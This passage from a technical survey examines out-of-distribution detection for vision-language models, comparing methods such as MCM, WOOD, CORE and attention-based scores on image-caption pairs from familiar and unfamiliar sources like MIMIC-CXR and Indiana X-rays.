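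MCM works well when the foreign images show different subjects from the familiar data. Ming and colleagues used CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, as the familiar data and tested MCM on images of nature, scenes and textures whose categories did not overlap with the birds. The AUROC averaged 98.66% and the FPR95 averaged 7.09%. But when Duong and colleagues ran MCM with the same size of CLIP model on photographs of birds from COCO, a general collection of captioned photographs, the AUROC was 81.42% and the FPR95 was 62.72%. A foreign photograph of a bird still resembles the description of some bird species, so it matches the list of classes fairly well.

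MCM's scores for familiar chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and foreign ones from the Indiana collection overlapped almost completely, with an AUROC of 50.92%. Duong and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's lack of medical training data. That is probably part of the reason, but even a model that interpreted X-rays perfectly would match images from both collections to the same diagnoses.

### Soft and hard environments

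How much overlap is too much? Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, give a formula for it. They call a set of images with its class names an environment, and score an image by its largest cosine with the class names of the familiar environment, without the division that MCM adds. Let m be the average score of familiar images and m′ the average score of images from the other environment. The score gap is

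γ = m − m′.

For a chosen margin η > 0, the other environment is soft if γ ≥ η and hard if γ ≤ η. A soft environment comes with a guarantee,

AUROC ≥ η² / (η² + ν),

where ν is the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores. To prove it, Sekeh and Wisell draw one familiar and one foreign image and subtract the foreign score from the familiar one. The difference has mean γ and variance ν, and Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with these values, limits how often it can be zero or negative. The proof assumes only that the two images are drawn independently and that the scores are bounded, which cosines always are.

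A lower bound on AUROC that holds for every distribution has to be conservative. With a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group, the bound is 76%, whereas the AUROC would be about 96% if the scores were normally distributed. With a gap of 0.01, the bound drops to 11%, which is useless, and the AUROC for normal scores would be about 64%.

Sekeh and Wisell's result for hard environments is weaker than their statement that no threshold can reject such inputs while keeping the familiar ones. For example, all familiar images might score between 0.299 and 0.301 and all foreign ones between 0.289 and 0.291. The gap is 0.01, so the environment is hard for any margin of 0.01 or more, yet a threshold of 0.295 separates the groups perfectly. Their theorem sets separate minimums for the shares of familiar and foreign images accepted. These minimums are close together, but the actual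 shares can be far apart. Whether a small gap prevents detection depends on the spread of the scores, which is not part of the definition of "hard". The theory does put an upper bound on the AUROC when the gap is negative, meaning that foreign images match the class names better than familiar ones do.

Another of their results explains why foreign birds are harder to detect than foreign landscapes. If δ is 1 minus the average cosine between a familiar image and the name of its true class, and σ is 1 minus the average cosine between familiar and foreign images, then

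m′ ≥ 1 − (√δ + √σ)².

Foreign images that lie close to familiar ones must therefore also lie fairly close to the familiar class names. For the original CLIP, this limit is too weak to be useful. Ming and colleagues found that 95% of familiar images have a cosine of about 0.26 or more with their closest class name, which suggests that δ is around 0.7. With σ = 0.1, the minimum average cosine between foreign images and class names is then −0.33, which any plausible average would exceed. If fine-tuning reduced δ to 0.1, the minimum would rise to 0.6. Better alignment between images and class names could therefore also raise the scores of similar foreign images.

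Adding classes to the list can also make the detector accept more foreign images. A new class can raise an image's largest cosine but cannot lower it, so at a fixed threshold the detector still accepts every foreign image it accepted before and may accept others.

Sekeh and Wisell ran no experiments, and their score compares images with class names, but their proof of the AUROC guarantee also works for the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption. The gap is the average similarity of in-distribution pairs minus that of out-of-distribution pairs. It should be large when images and captions are misaligned. For matching pairs from a new domain, it should be small if the encoders handle the familiar and new sources about equally well.

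### Adding familiar images to the comparison

Correct matches can have cosines as low as 0.26 because CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. An image of a sparrow therefore lies much closer to images of other things than to the words "a photo of a sparrow". Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating the Modality Gap* that this causes false acceptances, because an out-of-distribution image may lie on the side of the image region closest to the class names.

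Their simplest fix needs no training. For each class, they average the vectors of its familiar images, compute the MCM score against these averages as well as against the class names, and take the mean of the two scores. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this lowered the average FPR95 from 32.58% to 24.18%. They also built SUPREME, which adjusts the text prompts and learns mappings between the two regions from 16 images per class. On ImageNet-1k, its average FPR95 was 20.70%, compared with 42.74% for MCM.

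It isn't clear that a smaller modality gap explains these results. MCM uses no familiar images at all, so the averages add information about what familiar images look like, which would help even if there were no gap. Wang and colleagues also measured the gap itself. For photographs of textures it barely changed, from 0.937 with the original CLIP to 0.927 with SUPREME, while the FPR95 on those photographs fell from 57.77% to 34.88%. (For the familiar ImageNet images it did shrink, from 0.868 to 0.614, which may have helped to set them apart.)

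SUPREME still misses many foreign images that resemble familiar ones. It accepted 71.44% of foreign images on the part of the OpenOOD benchmark with similar categories, compared with 20.92% on the part with dissimilar ones. Wang and colleagues did not test captions, or images of the same categories from another source. Still, comparing an image with familiar images is a step towards measuring how familiar it is, as well as how well it matches the text.

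### WOOD: one score for fit and one for familiarity

Duong and colleagues' detector, WOOD, has one component that scores how well the image and caption match and another that classifies their combined features as familiar or foreign. They tested it on the X-ray pairs already described, with MIMIC-CXR as the familiar data, and on two collections of photographs. When CUB-200 was the familiar data, the new-domain pairs were bird photographs from COCO with their captions. When COCO was the familiar data, the new-domain pairs came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned images from the web. The corrupted photographs had blurred patches instead of whitened ones.

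WOOD trains on labelled outliers. The researchers replaced 3% of the familiar training pairs with pairs labelled as OOD, 1% each misaligned, new-domain and corrupted. The test data contained equal numbers of all four kinds of pair.

#### How it works

WOOD starts from CLIP's two encoders and continues to train them. For a familiar image, the cosine with its own caption should exceed the cosine with any other caption in the training batch by a margin m, usually 0.2. If s is the cosine with its own caption and s′ the cosine with another, the loss is

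max(0, m − s + s′).

This is a hinge loss, which is zero when the condition holds and grows steadily when it does not. With s = 0.30 and s′ = 0.15, the loss is 0.05. For an image labelled as an outlier, the loss is max(0, s′ − m) for every caption in the batch, including its own. Training therefore lowers the similarity between a photograph from another source and its caption even when the caption is correct, so the similarity score no longer depends only on how well the caption fits the image.

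The match probability is P_cl = sigmoid(s/0.1), where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

For the other component, a small network computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the 512 image features, and another network does the same for the 512 text features. WOOD multiplies each feature by its weight and concatenates the results:

h = [g_v ⊗ v ; g_t ⊗ t],

where ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A penalty on the sum of the weights encourages the networks to keep only useful features. A three-layer classifier then computes P_bc, the probability that the pair is familiar, from h. Unlike a gate that adds the two inputs, this design keeps their features apart.

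The final score is

P_ood = 1 − P_bc · P_cl.

A pair gets a low P_ood only if both probabilities are high. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | P_bc (familiar) | P_cl (matching) | P_ood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and matching | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| New-domain | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Misaligned | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first pair and flag the other two, although each of them looks normal on one of the components.

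When Duong and colleagues replaced the hinge loss with a version of CLIP's usual loss, the AUROC over all three kinds of anomaly fell sharply on the two harder collections, from 95.18% to 81.42% on CUB-200 and from 94.48% to 86.90% on MIMIC-CXR. Removing the feature weights made little difference on CUB-200 but lowered the AUROC on MIMIC-CXR to 84.41%. The researchers point to the length of the MIMIC-CXR reports, which average about 40 words, as a reason it helps to pick out the informative features.

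#### What each component detects

Duong and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the components. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the FPR95, in per cent:

| Familiar data | Detector | Misaligned | New-domain | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | Similarity alone | 90.84 / 31.67 | 86.94 / 40.08 | 51.19 / 94.67 |
| | Classifier alone | 49.26 / 93.25 | 97.62 / 7.25 | 88.74 / 33.83 |
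| | Both | 91.71 / 28.47 | 99.08 / 3.63 | 96.73 / 6.83 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Similarity alone | 86.75 / 51.52 | 86.75 / 48.50 | 51.52 / 94.48 |
| | Classifier alone | 68.34 / 85.91 | 99.32 / 3.39 | 51.21 / 95.00 |
| | Both | 89.02 / 37.66 | 99.81 / 0.47 | 96.95 / 8.03 |
| COCO | Similarity alone | 99.73 / 1.60 | 90.43 / 27.12 | 53.59 / 94.02 |
| | Classifier alone | 77.90 / 80.91 | 99.48 / 2.02 | 96.80 / 10.22 |
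| | Both | 99.78 / 1.14 | 99.88 / 0.88 | 99.08 / 2.89 |

The test based only on image-caption similarity accepted 40.08% of the foreign birds and 48.50% of the Indiana X-rays, while the classifier alone accepted 7.25% and 3.39%. So how well an image and caption match is a poor measure of whether they come from a familiar source. The combined features still contained enough information to tell the sources apart.

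Training explains at least part of why similarity alone still reaches an AUROC of 86.94%, well above chance, despite the rotation argument. This version of WOOD was trained on labelled foreign pairs too, and the hinge loss taught the encoders to move the image and text vectors of these pairs apart. The result therefore does not show how well the original CLIP's similarity score would detect new-domain pairs. It might well do worse, but the paper does not measure it. The comparison methods do not measure it either, because they score images against class names.

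(The X-ray figures for similarity alone may also contain a misprint. The value 86.75 appears for two kinds of anomaly, and the three AUROCs average 75.01%, whereas the paper gives 72.58% for all anomalies together. In the other rows the two numbers agree to within a point. If the new-domain value is the wrong one, the correct AUROC would be nearer 79%.)

The classifier's failure on misaligned birds probably has a different cause. A misaligned pair consists of a familiar image and a familiar caption, and only the relation between them is wrong. The concatenated features come from CLIP vectors that encode this relation, and the classifier trained on labelled examples of such mismatches, yet its AUROC was 49.26%, no better than chance. Most likely, the classifier failed to use the available information because a few examples are not enough to learn how 512 image features should relate to 512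 text features, whereas cosine similarity measures the match directly.

The oddest result in the table is for corrupted X-rays, where each component alone performed at about chance (AUROCs of 51.52% and 51.21%) but WOOD reached 96.95% with both. Multiplying two uninformative probabilities would not normally produce a good detector. The single-component versions were trained separately, so joint training must have changed the features. The table therefore does not isolate how much each component contributes to the full system.

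A version of WOOD that trains only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder supports this reading. With both components in place, it accepted 1.28% of the Indiana pairs but 93.97% of the corrupted X-rays. Differences between the two hospitals were easy to detect with most of CLIP unchanged, but earlier layers evidently had to change before the vectors represented white patches on an X-ray in a usable way. So this anomaly was lost or very faint before any fusion took place.

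Corruption can make a model less accurate without disturbing the match between image and caption. In a separate test, Duong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features to identify the bird species in CUB-200. Blurring 10% of the patches in every test image lowered the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed and mistaken labels, from 77.62% to 66.74%. WOOD's similarity component barely distinguished corrupted images from clean ones. A blurred photograph may still fit its caption about as well as before, even when it has lost the details that distinguish two species.

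#### What the classifier may have learned

An FPR95 of 0.47% on the Indiana pairs is impressive, but its significance depends on what the classifier recognises. For CUB-200, the captions alone might be enough to identify the source. They describe plumage, as in Duong and colleagues' example "medium size bird with brown and white speckled wings", whereas COCO captions describe scenes, as in "two black birds are floating around in the river". A reader could sort most of these captions by source without seeing the photographs.

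For X-rays, the images alone may be enough to detect a different source. The comparison method CLIP-BCE fine-tunes CLIP on the same labelled outliers but compares images with class names and does not use the reports. It accepted 1.16% of the Indiana X-rays, fewer than WOOD's classifier alone. On CUB-200 it accepted 29.50% of the foreign birds, compared with 7.25% for the classifier, so captions probably helped there, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Duong and colleagues did not train the same classifier on image features alone or text features alone. Their results therefore show that the fused features contain information about the source, but not whether fusion removed some of it.

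This form of fusion is also mild, and WOOD trains its weights specifically to preserve the information that distinguishes outliers. The last vector of a language model that takes image tokens as input might give a classifier much less of that information.

The most serious limitation is that the outliers in training and testing came from the same datasets. Duong and colleagues trained WOOD on labelled pairs from Indiana and tested it on other pairs from Indiana. It may have learned to recognise that collection, including incidental details of how its files were prepared, without learning anything about hospitals in general. To find out, they would have had to test it on X-rays and reports from a third hospital, which they did not do. Developers who have no pairs from another source to label can construct synthetic outliers, but these may not resemble the inputs that actually arrive either.

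## Why output confidence misses the anomaly

Unlike WOOD, output confidence needs no labelled foreign pairs for training, because the model already computes it when it produces an answer. But it can miss a foreign pair for two reasons. Fusion may have erased most of the difference, in which case the total variation limit applies to every score computed from the output. Or the fused vectors may still differ, but in a way that has little effect on the output. The second failure is easier to repair, because a detector can use h directly without changing the model.

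### Softmax probability and energy

In a classifier, the last layer multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row for each possible answer. The result is a list of numbers called logits, ℓ = Wh. (Most networks also add a constant to each logit.) The most common confidence score is the largest softmax probability,

S_MSP = maxᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T),

where T is a temperature, normally 1. MCM applies the same formula to cosines. The energy score is

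S_energy = log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

The softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level. With two possible answers, the logits (2, −2) and (12, 8) both give a largest probability of 0.982, but their energy scores are 2.02 and 12.02. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, reports that the energy score was proposed because softmax confidence can become arbitrarily high on OOD inputs.

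### What the output layer leaves out

Suppose h has two entries and the logits are (h₁, −h₁), so the output layer uses h₁ and ignores h₂. Familiar inputs of the first class have mean (2, 0), and both features vary independently with variance 1. The last column gives the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean:

| h | Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, −2) | 0.982 | 2.02 | 0 |
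| (2, 10) | (2, −2) | 0.982 | 2.02 | 100 |
| (5, 10) | (5, −5) | 0.99995 | 5.00 | 109 |

Fusion erases nothing in this example, but both confidence scores still miss the anomalies. The second input is 10 standard deviations from anything familiar, yet it gets the same scores as a typical input. The third is even further away, and both scores make it look like the most normal of the three.

Real classifiers often have many such directions. ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so at least 1,048 directions of h have no effect on any logit. The loss depends on h only through the logits, so training does not directly penalize information about the source in those directions. Ray and Srivastava cite work by Kamoi and Kobayashi, who traced the success of the Mahalanobis distance in anomaly detection to information that is not useful for classification.

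In a language model, by contrast, the full list of logits could preserve everything in h. The last vector in MedGemma 4B has 2,560 entries, and the vocabulary has far more tokens. Information would then be lost when the logits are reduced to a single confidence value, and a detector that used the whole list might still find the anomaly.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a large family of networks tend to become more confident as inputs become stranger. A ReLU network replaces negative values with zero between its layers and otherwise applies only linear operations. Its input space therefore splits into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a.

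As α grows, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, the differences between logits change linearly with α, and the largest softmax probability approaches 1 unless the leading logits grow at exactly the same rate. For two answers whose logits differ by α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10.

Salehi and colleagues point out that pixel values have a maximum, which limits this effect for images. An X-ray from Indiana also has pixel values in the same range as one from Boston. The proof doesn't carry over directly to transformers, which most current vision-language models use, because they rescale their vectors between layers and attention is not piecewise linear. So the theorem shows that distance from the training data need not lower confidence, but it does not explain the failure on new-domain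 pairs. Hein and colleagues also lowered confidence far from the training data by training for it, with about the same classification error as standard training.

### Scoring the neglected part

If the output layer neglects part of h, a detector can score that part separately. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, do this for image classifiers. Let w be the row of W for the predicted class. They split the feature vector into

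h∥ = (h · w / ‖w‖²) w and h⊥ = h − h∥.

The first part determines the logit of the predicted class, and the second, the residual, is at right angles to w. In the example above, (2, 10) splits into (2, 0) and (0, 10). For each class, CORE averages the residuals of familiar training images to find their typical direction. It then measures the cosine between that direction and a new image's residual, puts the cosine and the energy score on a common scale, and adds them. About 13 images per class were enough for ImageNet.

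The researchers tested five classifiers, each on eight OOD datasets, and compared CORE with 16 other scores. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent:

| Classifier and familiar data | Softmax | Energy | Residual alone | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
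| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 85.0 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Average | 79.2 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 |

The residual contains information that the energy score misses, since adding it helped in all five cases. The gain is moderate, though, as CORE's FPR95 still averaged 59.2%, compared with 66.3% for energy alone. The best competitor by AUROC, a Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features, reached 83.6%.

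The residual that Yang and colleagues measured is orthogonal only to the weights of the predicted class, so the logits of the other classes may depend on it. They overstate this when they describe the residual as everything the classifier discards. ViT-B has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its output layer may have no unused direction. ViM is a stricter test because, by their account, it measures the length of the component in the output layer's null space and combines it with energy. It averaged 81.6%, one point above energy. Most of CORE's advantage may therefore come from comparing the residual with typical images of the same class, rather than from features that the output layer ignores. None of the five classifiers takes text as input, so the experiment does not show how much of an anomaly remains after fusion.

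### Anomalies in visual question answering

An older study applied confidence scores to models that do combine image and text. Lee, Cheon and Han (2020), in *Regularizing Attention Networks for Anomaly Detection in Visual Question Answering*, tested four systems of that time (BUTD, MHB+ATT, BAN and MCAN), all of which choose an answer from a fixed list. The researchers trained them on VQA v2, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, and defined five detection tasks:

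| Task | Image | Text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign image | OOD | ID | A handwritten digit with an ordinary question |
| Foreign text | ID | OOD | A sentence from a film review instead of a question |
| Both foreign | OOD | OOD | A handwritten digit with a sentence from a film review |
| Irrelevant question | ID | ID | A question about an airliner that is not in the photograph |
| Undefined answer | ID | ID | A sign that reads "reduce speed", which is not on the answer list |

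When shown handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, BUTD always answered with high confidence that the images contained no number. Across five collections of out-of-distribution images and all four systems, the largest softmax probability had an AUROC between 54% and 61%. These images look nothing like everyday photographs, and Lee and colleagues note that similar scores come close to 100% in systems that process only images.

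They proposed using attention instead. Before fusion, each system computes attention weights between the objects it detects in the image and the question or its individual words. For an ordinary pair, at least one weight should be large, such as the one linking the word "dog" to a dog. The score is the largest weight,

S_MAP = maxᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight between object i and word j, and all the weights add up to 1.

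To strengthen this signal, they fine-tuned the systems on anomalous pairs with an extra term in the training objective, which training maximizes:

λ Σᵢⱼ log(1 − Aᵢⱼ).

The term is largest when all the weights are equal. With two weights, (0.5, 0.5) gives a sum of −1.39 and (0.9, 0.1) gives −2.41. Fine-tuning therefore discourages strong attention on anomalous pairs. For comparison, the systems were also trained with outlier exposure, which here meant teaching them to spread their probability evenly over all answers when the input is anomalous. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for detecting the handwritten digits. All columns except the first use a temperature chosen to improve detection.

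| System | Softmax | Softmax with temperature | Softmax after outlier exposure | Attention | Attention after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 60.3 | 71.5 | 75.0 | 89.0 | 97.8 |
| MHB+ATT | 54.2 | 42.4 | 95.9 | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| BAN | 54.8 | 35.0 | 54.1 | 99.0 | 100 |
| MCAN | 58.7 | 58.1 | 64.0 | 84.1 | 95.1 |

Unlike WOOD's test, this one included image collections that were not used in fine-tuning, including the digits. Fine-tuning the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, and outlier exposure lowered it by 0.9 to 7.7 points.

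The choice of training anomalies strongly affected detection. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BUTD on film reviews alone, its AUROC rose from 76.4% to 99.8% for foreign text from a news collection but fell from 90.5% to 57.6% for foreign photographs. BAN and MCAN, the two systems with several sets of attention weights, were also worse at detecting irrelevant questions. On questions with false assumptions about what the image shows, their detection accuracy was 59.7% and 56.6%, compared with 89.1% for MHB+ATT. This result is relevant to current models, which have many more sets of attention weights.

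#### Did fusion erase the difference?

Lee and colleagues give two explanations for the failure of softmax confidence. One is that the output estimates the probability of an answer given the image and question, not the probability of encountering that pair. Their results for undefined answers, where the pair is ordinary but no answer on the list fits, support this. Softmax confidence worked well in these cases, with an AUROC between 81.3% and 90.7%, while attention, which depends on the match between image and question, reached only 51.3% to 71.5%.

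Their other explanation is that fusion hides the source of the abnormality. As evidence, they plot BUTD's fused vectors with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional vectors on a flat map and keeps neighbours together where possible. Foreign images with ordinary questions blend in with normal pairs, whereas foreign text stands out. BUTD fuses by multiplying image and question features entry by entry, so a question feature near zero can suppress the corresponding image feature. But two groups that overlap on the map may be easy to separate in the original space, because t-SNE reduces the vectors to two dimensions.

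Fusion seems to have left some information about whether an image was a digit or a photograph. BAN's AUROC of 35.0% means that it was usually more confident about digits than about photographs, so its output must have contained some of this information, and reversing the score would give 65.0%. Temperature alone raised BUTD's AUROC to 71.5% without changing its features. However, attention detected the digits far better in every system before fine-tuning, so the difference was available before fusion. A detector trained on the fused vectors could have shown how much of it remained there, but the researchers did not train one.

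### Accuracy on unfamiliar question sets

Failing to detect an unfamiliar pair would matter less if the model still answered correctly. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) measured how much accuracy two models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, lose when the questions come from another dataset. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets and tested it on all four.

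The drop was largest on VizWiz, which contains photographs and spoken questions from blind people. A generative version of ALBEF scored 47.1% on VizWiz after fine-tuning on that dataset and 19.8% after fine-tuning on VQA v2. Even the smallest drop in the main comparison was 5.3 percentage points, which occurred on the Visual Genome test when VQA v2 replaced Visual Genome as the training data.

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the scoring. The benchmarks compare answers as strings, so "table" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "on table". When people judged ViLBERT's answers, its accuracy rose by up to 33.5 percentage points, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets shrank but did not close. Also, 28% of VizWiz questions are unanswerable, and a model trained on VQA v2 has had little opportunity to learn to respond "unanswerable".

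Agrawal and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results do not show whether it fell along with accuracy. Their examples suggest that it might stay high when the question alone makes an answer likely. For example, when asked what protective gear a skateboarder was wearing, ViLBERT fine-tuned on Visual Genome sometimes answered "helmet", although he was wearing none.

### Confidence in generated answers

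*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) turns a generative model's token probabilities into one confidence score by taking their mean,

c = (1/n) Σᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, v, t),

where y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the answer. This measures how predictable the wording is, which is only partly a matter of whether the answer is right. Say a model writes "No pneumothorax is seen." as five tokens, with a probability of 0.55 for "No" and 0.98 for each of the others. The mean is 0.89, although the medical decision was close to a coin toss.

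A model can also be confident because of the text alone. Suppose that 95% of the answers to "Is there a pneumothorax?" in its training data were "no". If an unfamiliar X-ray gives the model no usable information, it should assign "no" a probability of 0.95. A familiar X-ray with a faint line near the edge of the lung might lower that probability to 0.7. The model is then more confident about the unfamiliar X-ray, even though it handles probabilities correctly in both cases.

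#### How much confidence depends on the image

Removing the image directly tests for such a text prior. *NoLan* (2026) measured the entropy of LLaVA-1.5's output, which is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the entropy was 4.19 with the image and 3.55 without it, so the model was more certain when it had only the text. On POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture, the entropy was 0.65 with the image and 0.69 without it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 in natural units, so the model may have been undecided without the image, and the POPE values don't show that the text alone produced confident answers.

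*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses the same comparison to build a better confidence score. It runs each question through a frozen model twice, once with the real image and once with the image blacked out, and records the model's hidden states (its internal vectors). A small network then learns from both sets to distinguish answers that depend on the image from answers that the text alone would produce. The score doesn't rely on output probabilities, but it could still rate an answer as well grounded when an out-of-distribution image influenced it.

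Confident errors are common when the image has little influence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) ranks benchmark questions by how sensitive a model's prediction is to the image and examines the least sensitive fifth. In that group, the share of answers that were both wrong and more confident than the model's median was 25–30% for most models on HallusionBench, 10–25% on MMVP and 5–15% on POPE. If half the answers in such a group were wrong and confidence were unrelated to correctness, the share would be about 25%.

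*VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,000 samples in which visual hallucination, rather than text priors, was the main cause of confident wrong answers. In these cases, the model described details that were absent or that it had misperceived. Flawed reasoning and priors that overrode the image accounted for the rest. Blacking out the image might not reveal such a hallucination, because the real image may well have affected the answer.

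#### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Instead of computing a probability, a user can ask the model how confident it is, but some models cannot answer reliably. In a pilot with five questions, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* obtained a usable number from SmolVLM only once, even with the best of three prompts.

When a model does give a confidence rating, the rating may depend little on the reasoning before it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before rating its own visual perception. In roughly 64–73% of cases, the distribution of its ratings barely changed. Calibration training, which is supposed to make confidence match accuracy, raised this share to 70–79%.

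Written reasoning also affects token probability. According to *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), each step commits the model further to one conclusion, so the final answer is easy to predict from the text before it. A high probability then indicates that the answer agrees with the reasoning, and the uncertainty about the image may have disappeared several sentences earlier. Sampling several complete answers and counting how many agree was a more robust measure, which stayed useful with reasoning and often improved.

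*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) compares how well all three signals match whether the answers are correct. Agreement between samples often did best, though token probability beat it on Qwen2.5-VL. Stated confidence did worse than token probability and was too high. Output confidence therefore contains useful information about errors, but both of the better signals need a threshold chosen on held-out questions, and a threshold that suits familiar questions may not suit unfamiliar ones.

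If the answer is a single token and the model writes no reasoning, agreement between samples, measured as the share that give the most likely answer, only estimates that token's probability. In the pneumothorax example, about 95 out of 100 samples would be "no" for the uninformative X-ray. Agreement can help when the model interprets the image differently across samples, but not when every sample follows the same text prior.

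### Predicting errors and detecting foreign inputs

These experiments on generated answers test whether confidence predicts errors, which is a different task from OOD detection. If a model answers 90 of 100 Boston pairs and 88 of 100 Indiana pairs correctly, a perfect error detector would flag the 22 wrong answers. It would be almost useless as an OOD detector, with an AUROC of 51%, because it would accept 88% of the Indiana pairs. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 100 Indiana pairs, including the 88 with correct answers, and miss the 10 errors on the Boston pairs. Improving performance on one task can harm performance on the other. Ray and Srivastava report that many scores that beat softmax confidence at OOD detection are worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar data.

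*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector to predict whether CLIP has assigned an image to the wrong class. It concatenates three vectors: the image vector, the text vector of the predicted class, and an average of the text vectors of all candidate classes, with weights that depend on the image. A small network, trained on examples where CLIP was right or wrong, turns these into a probability of error. Including all the classes helps because CLIP is more likely to misclassify an image when a similar class is on the list, as with a container ship and an ocean liner.

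On ImageNet, ViLU separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 89.5%, compared with 80.8% for MCM. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CLIP's correct predictions, ViLU also accepted about 30% of CLIP's errors, averaged over 13 datasets, compared with 70.6% for MCM.

However, ViLU was trained on examples from each of those datasets. When Lafon and colleagues trained it instead on CC12M, a large set of captioned web images, and tested it on 12 other datasets, it accepted 68.6% of errors on average, compared with 70.5% for MCM. It did better than MCM on 8 of the 12 datasets, although they write that it did better on all 12. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that ViLU overfits its training distribution, and these results fit that criticism. An error predictor fitted to Boston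 data may therefore lose most of its advantage on Indiana data, and if the change in data goes undetected, its low error estimates will still look trustworthy.

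## What measurements before and after fusion show

A researcher could test whether fusion hides an out-of-distribution image-text pair by scoring the same pairs with the same detector before and after fusion. Most published work measures only before or only after fusion, or changes something else between the two measurements.

### The test

Suppose a researcher uses MIMIC-CXR as the reference data and takes OOD image-text pairs from the Indiana collection. The researcher fits a separate Mahalanobis detector to each of four sets of features that one model produces for the MIMIC-CXR pairs: the image features, the text features, the two concatenated, and the fused vector from which the model computes its answer. The researcher also uses output confidence as a fifth score, and compares the AUROC and FPR95 of all five on the same held-out pairs from both collections.

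The concatenated features are the right baseline for the fused vector because they contain everything that fusion receives. If the Mahalanobis distance separates the two hospitals less well on the fused vector, either fusion removed the difference between them or the distance is less sensitive to it there. A classifier trained on labelled pairs from both hospitals can help distinguish these explanations. If it separates the hospitals equally well before and after fusion, the information survived and the distance score didn't capture it. If it succeeds only on the concatenated features, fusion probably erased most of the difference, although a more flexible classifier might still detect some.

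The comparison also has to hold depth constant. The fused vector has passed through many more layers than the image encoder's output, so a drop in AUROC might be due to the extra layers rather than the text. Models that put the image before the prompt make it simple to control for depth. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) swapped the prompts given to Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B and confirmed that the vectors at the image positions did not change at any layer they checked. When they put the prompt first, those vectors changed by up to 155.7. In the usual order, the image positions therefore provide image features unaffected by the prompt at every depth.

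Some of the test pairs should be out-of-distribution in only the image or only the text. The wording of an Indiana report might be enough to identify its source, so a detector using the fused vector could score well even if fusion had removed everything unusual about the X-ray. Pairing Indiana X-rays with a standard question would prevent this.

Several of the studies below include parts of the test, but none includes all of it. There may be no published study that runs the whole test on a current generative model.

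### Distances in PaliGemma

Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, measured how far nine question-answering datasets lie from VQA v2, both for each modality alone and for the two together. They used PaliGemma-3B, an open model from Google, and fine-tuned it on VQA v2. The last column gives its accuracy in per cent after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Difference from VQA v2 | Accuracy |
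|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 (held-out part) | None | 86.3 |
| IV-VQA | Objects irrelevant to the question removed from the image | 94.4 |
| CV-VQA | Relevant objects removed, which changes the answer | 69.4 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Questions reworded | 78.9 |
| VQA-CP | Different link between question types and answers | 86.2 |
| VQA-CE | Counterexamples to shortcuts that use both image and question | 71.7 |
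| AdVQA | Questions that people wrote to make a model fail | 49.8 |
| TextVQA | Questions about text in the image | 42.1 |
| VizWiz | Photographs and questions from blind users | 22.9 |
| OK-VQA | Questions that need outside knowledge | 48.3 |

Only the last three datasets, which Huang and colleagues call "far OOD", take both their images and their questions from other sources. These datasets are the closest to new-domain pairs.

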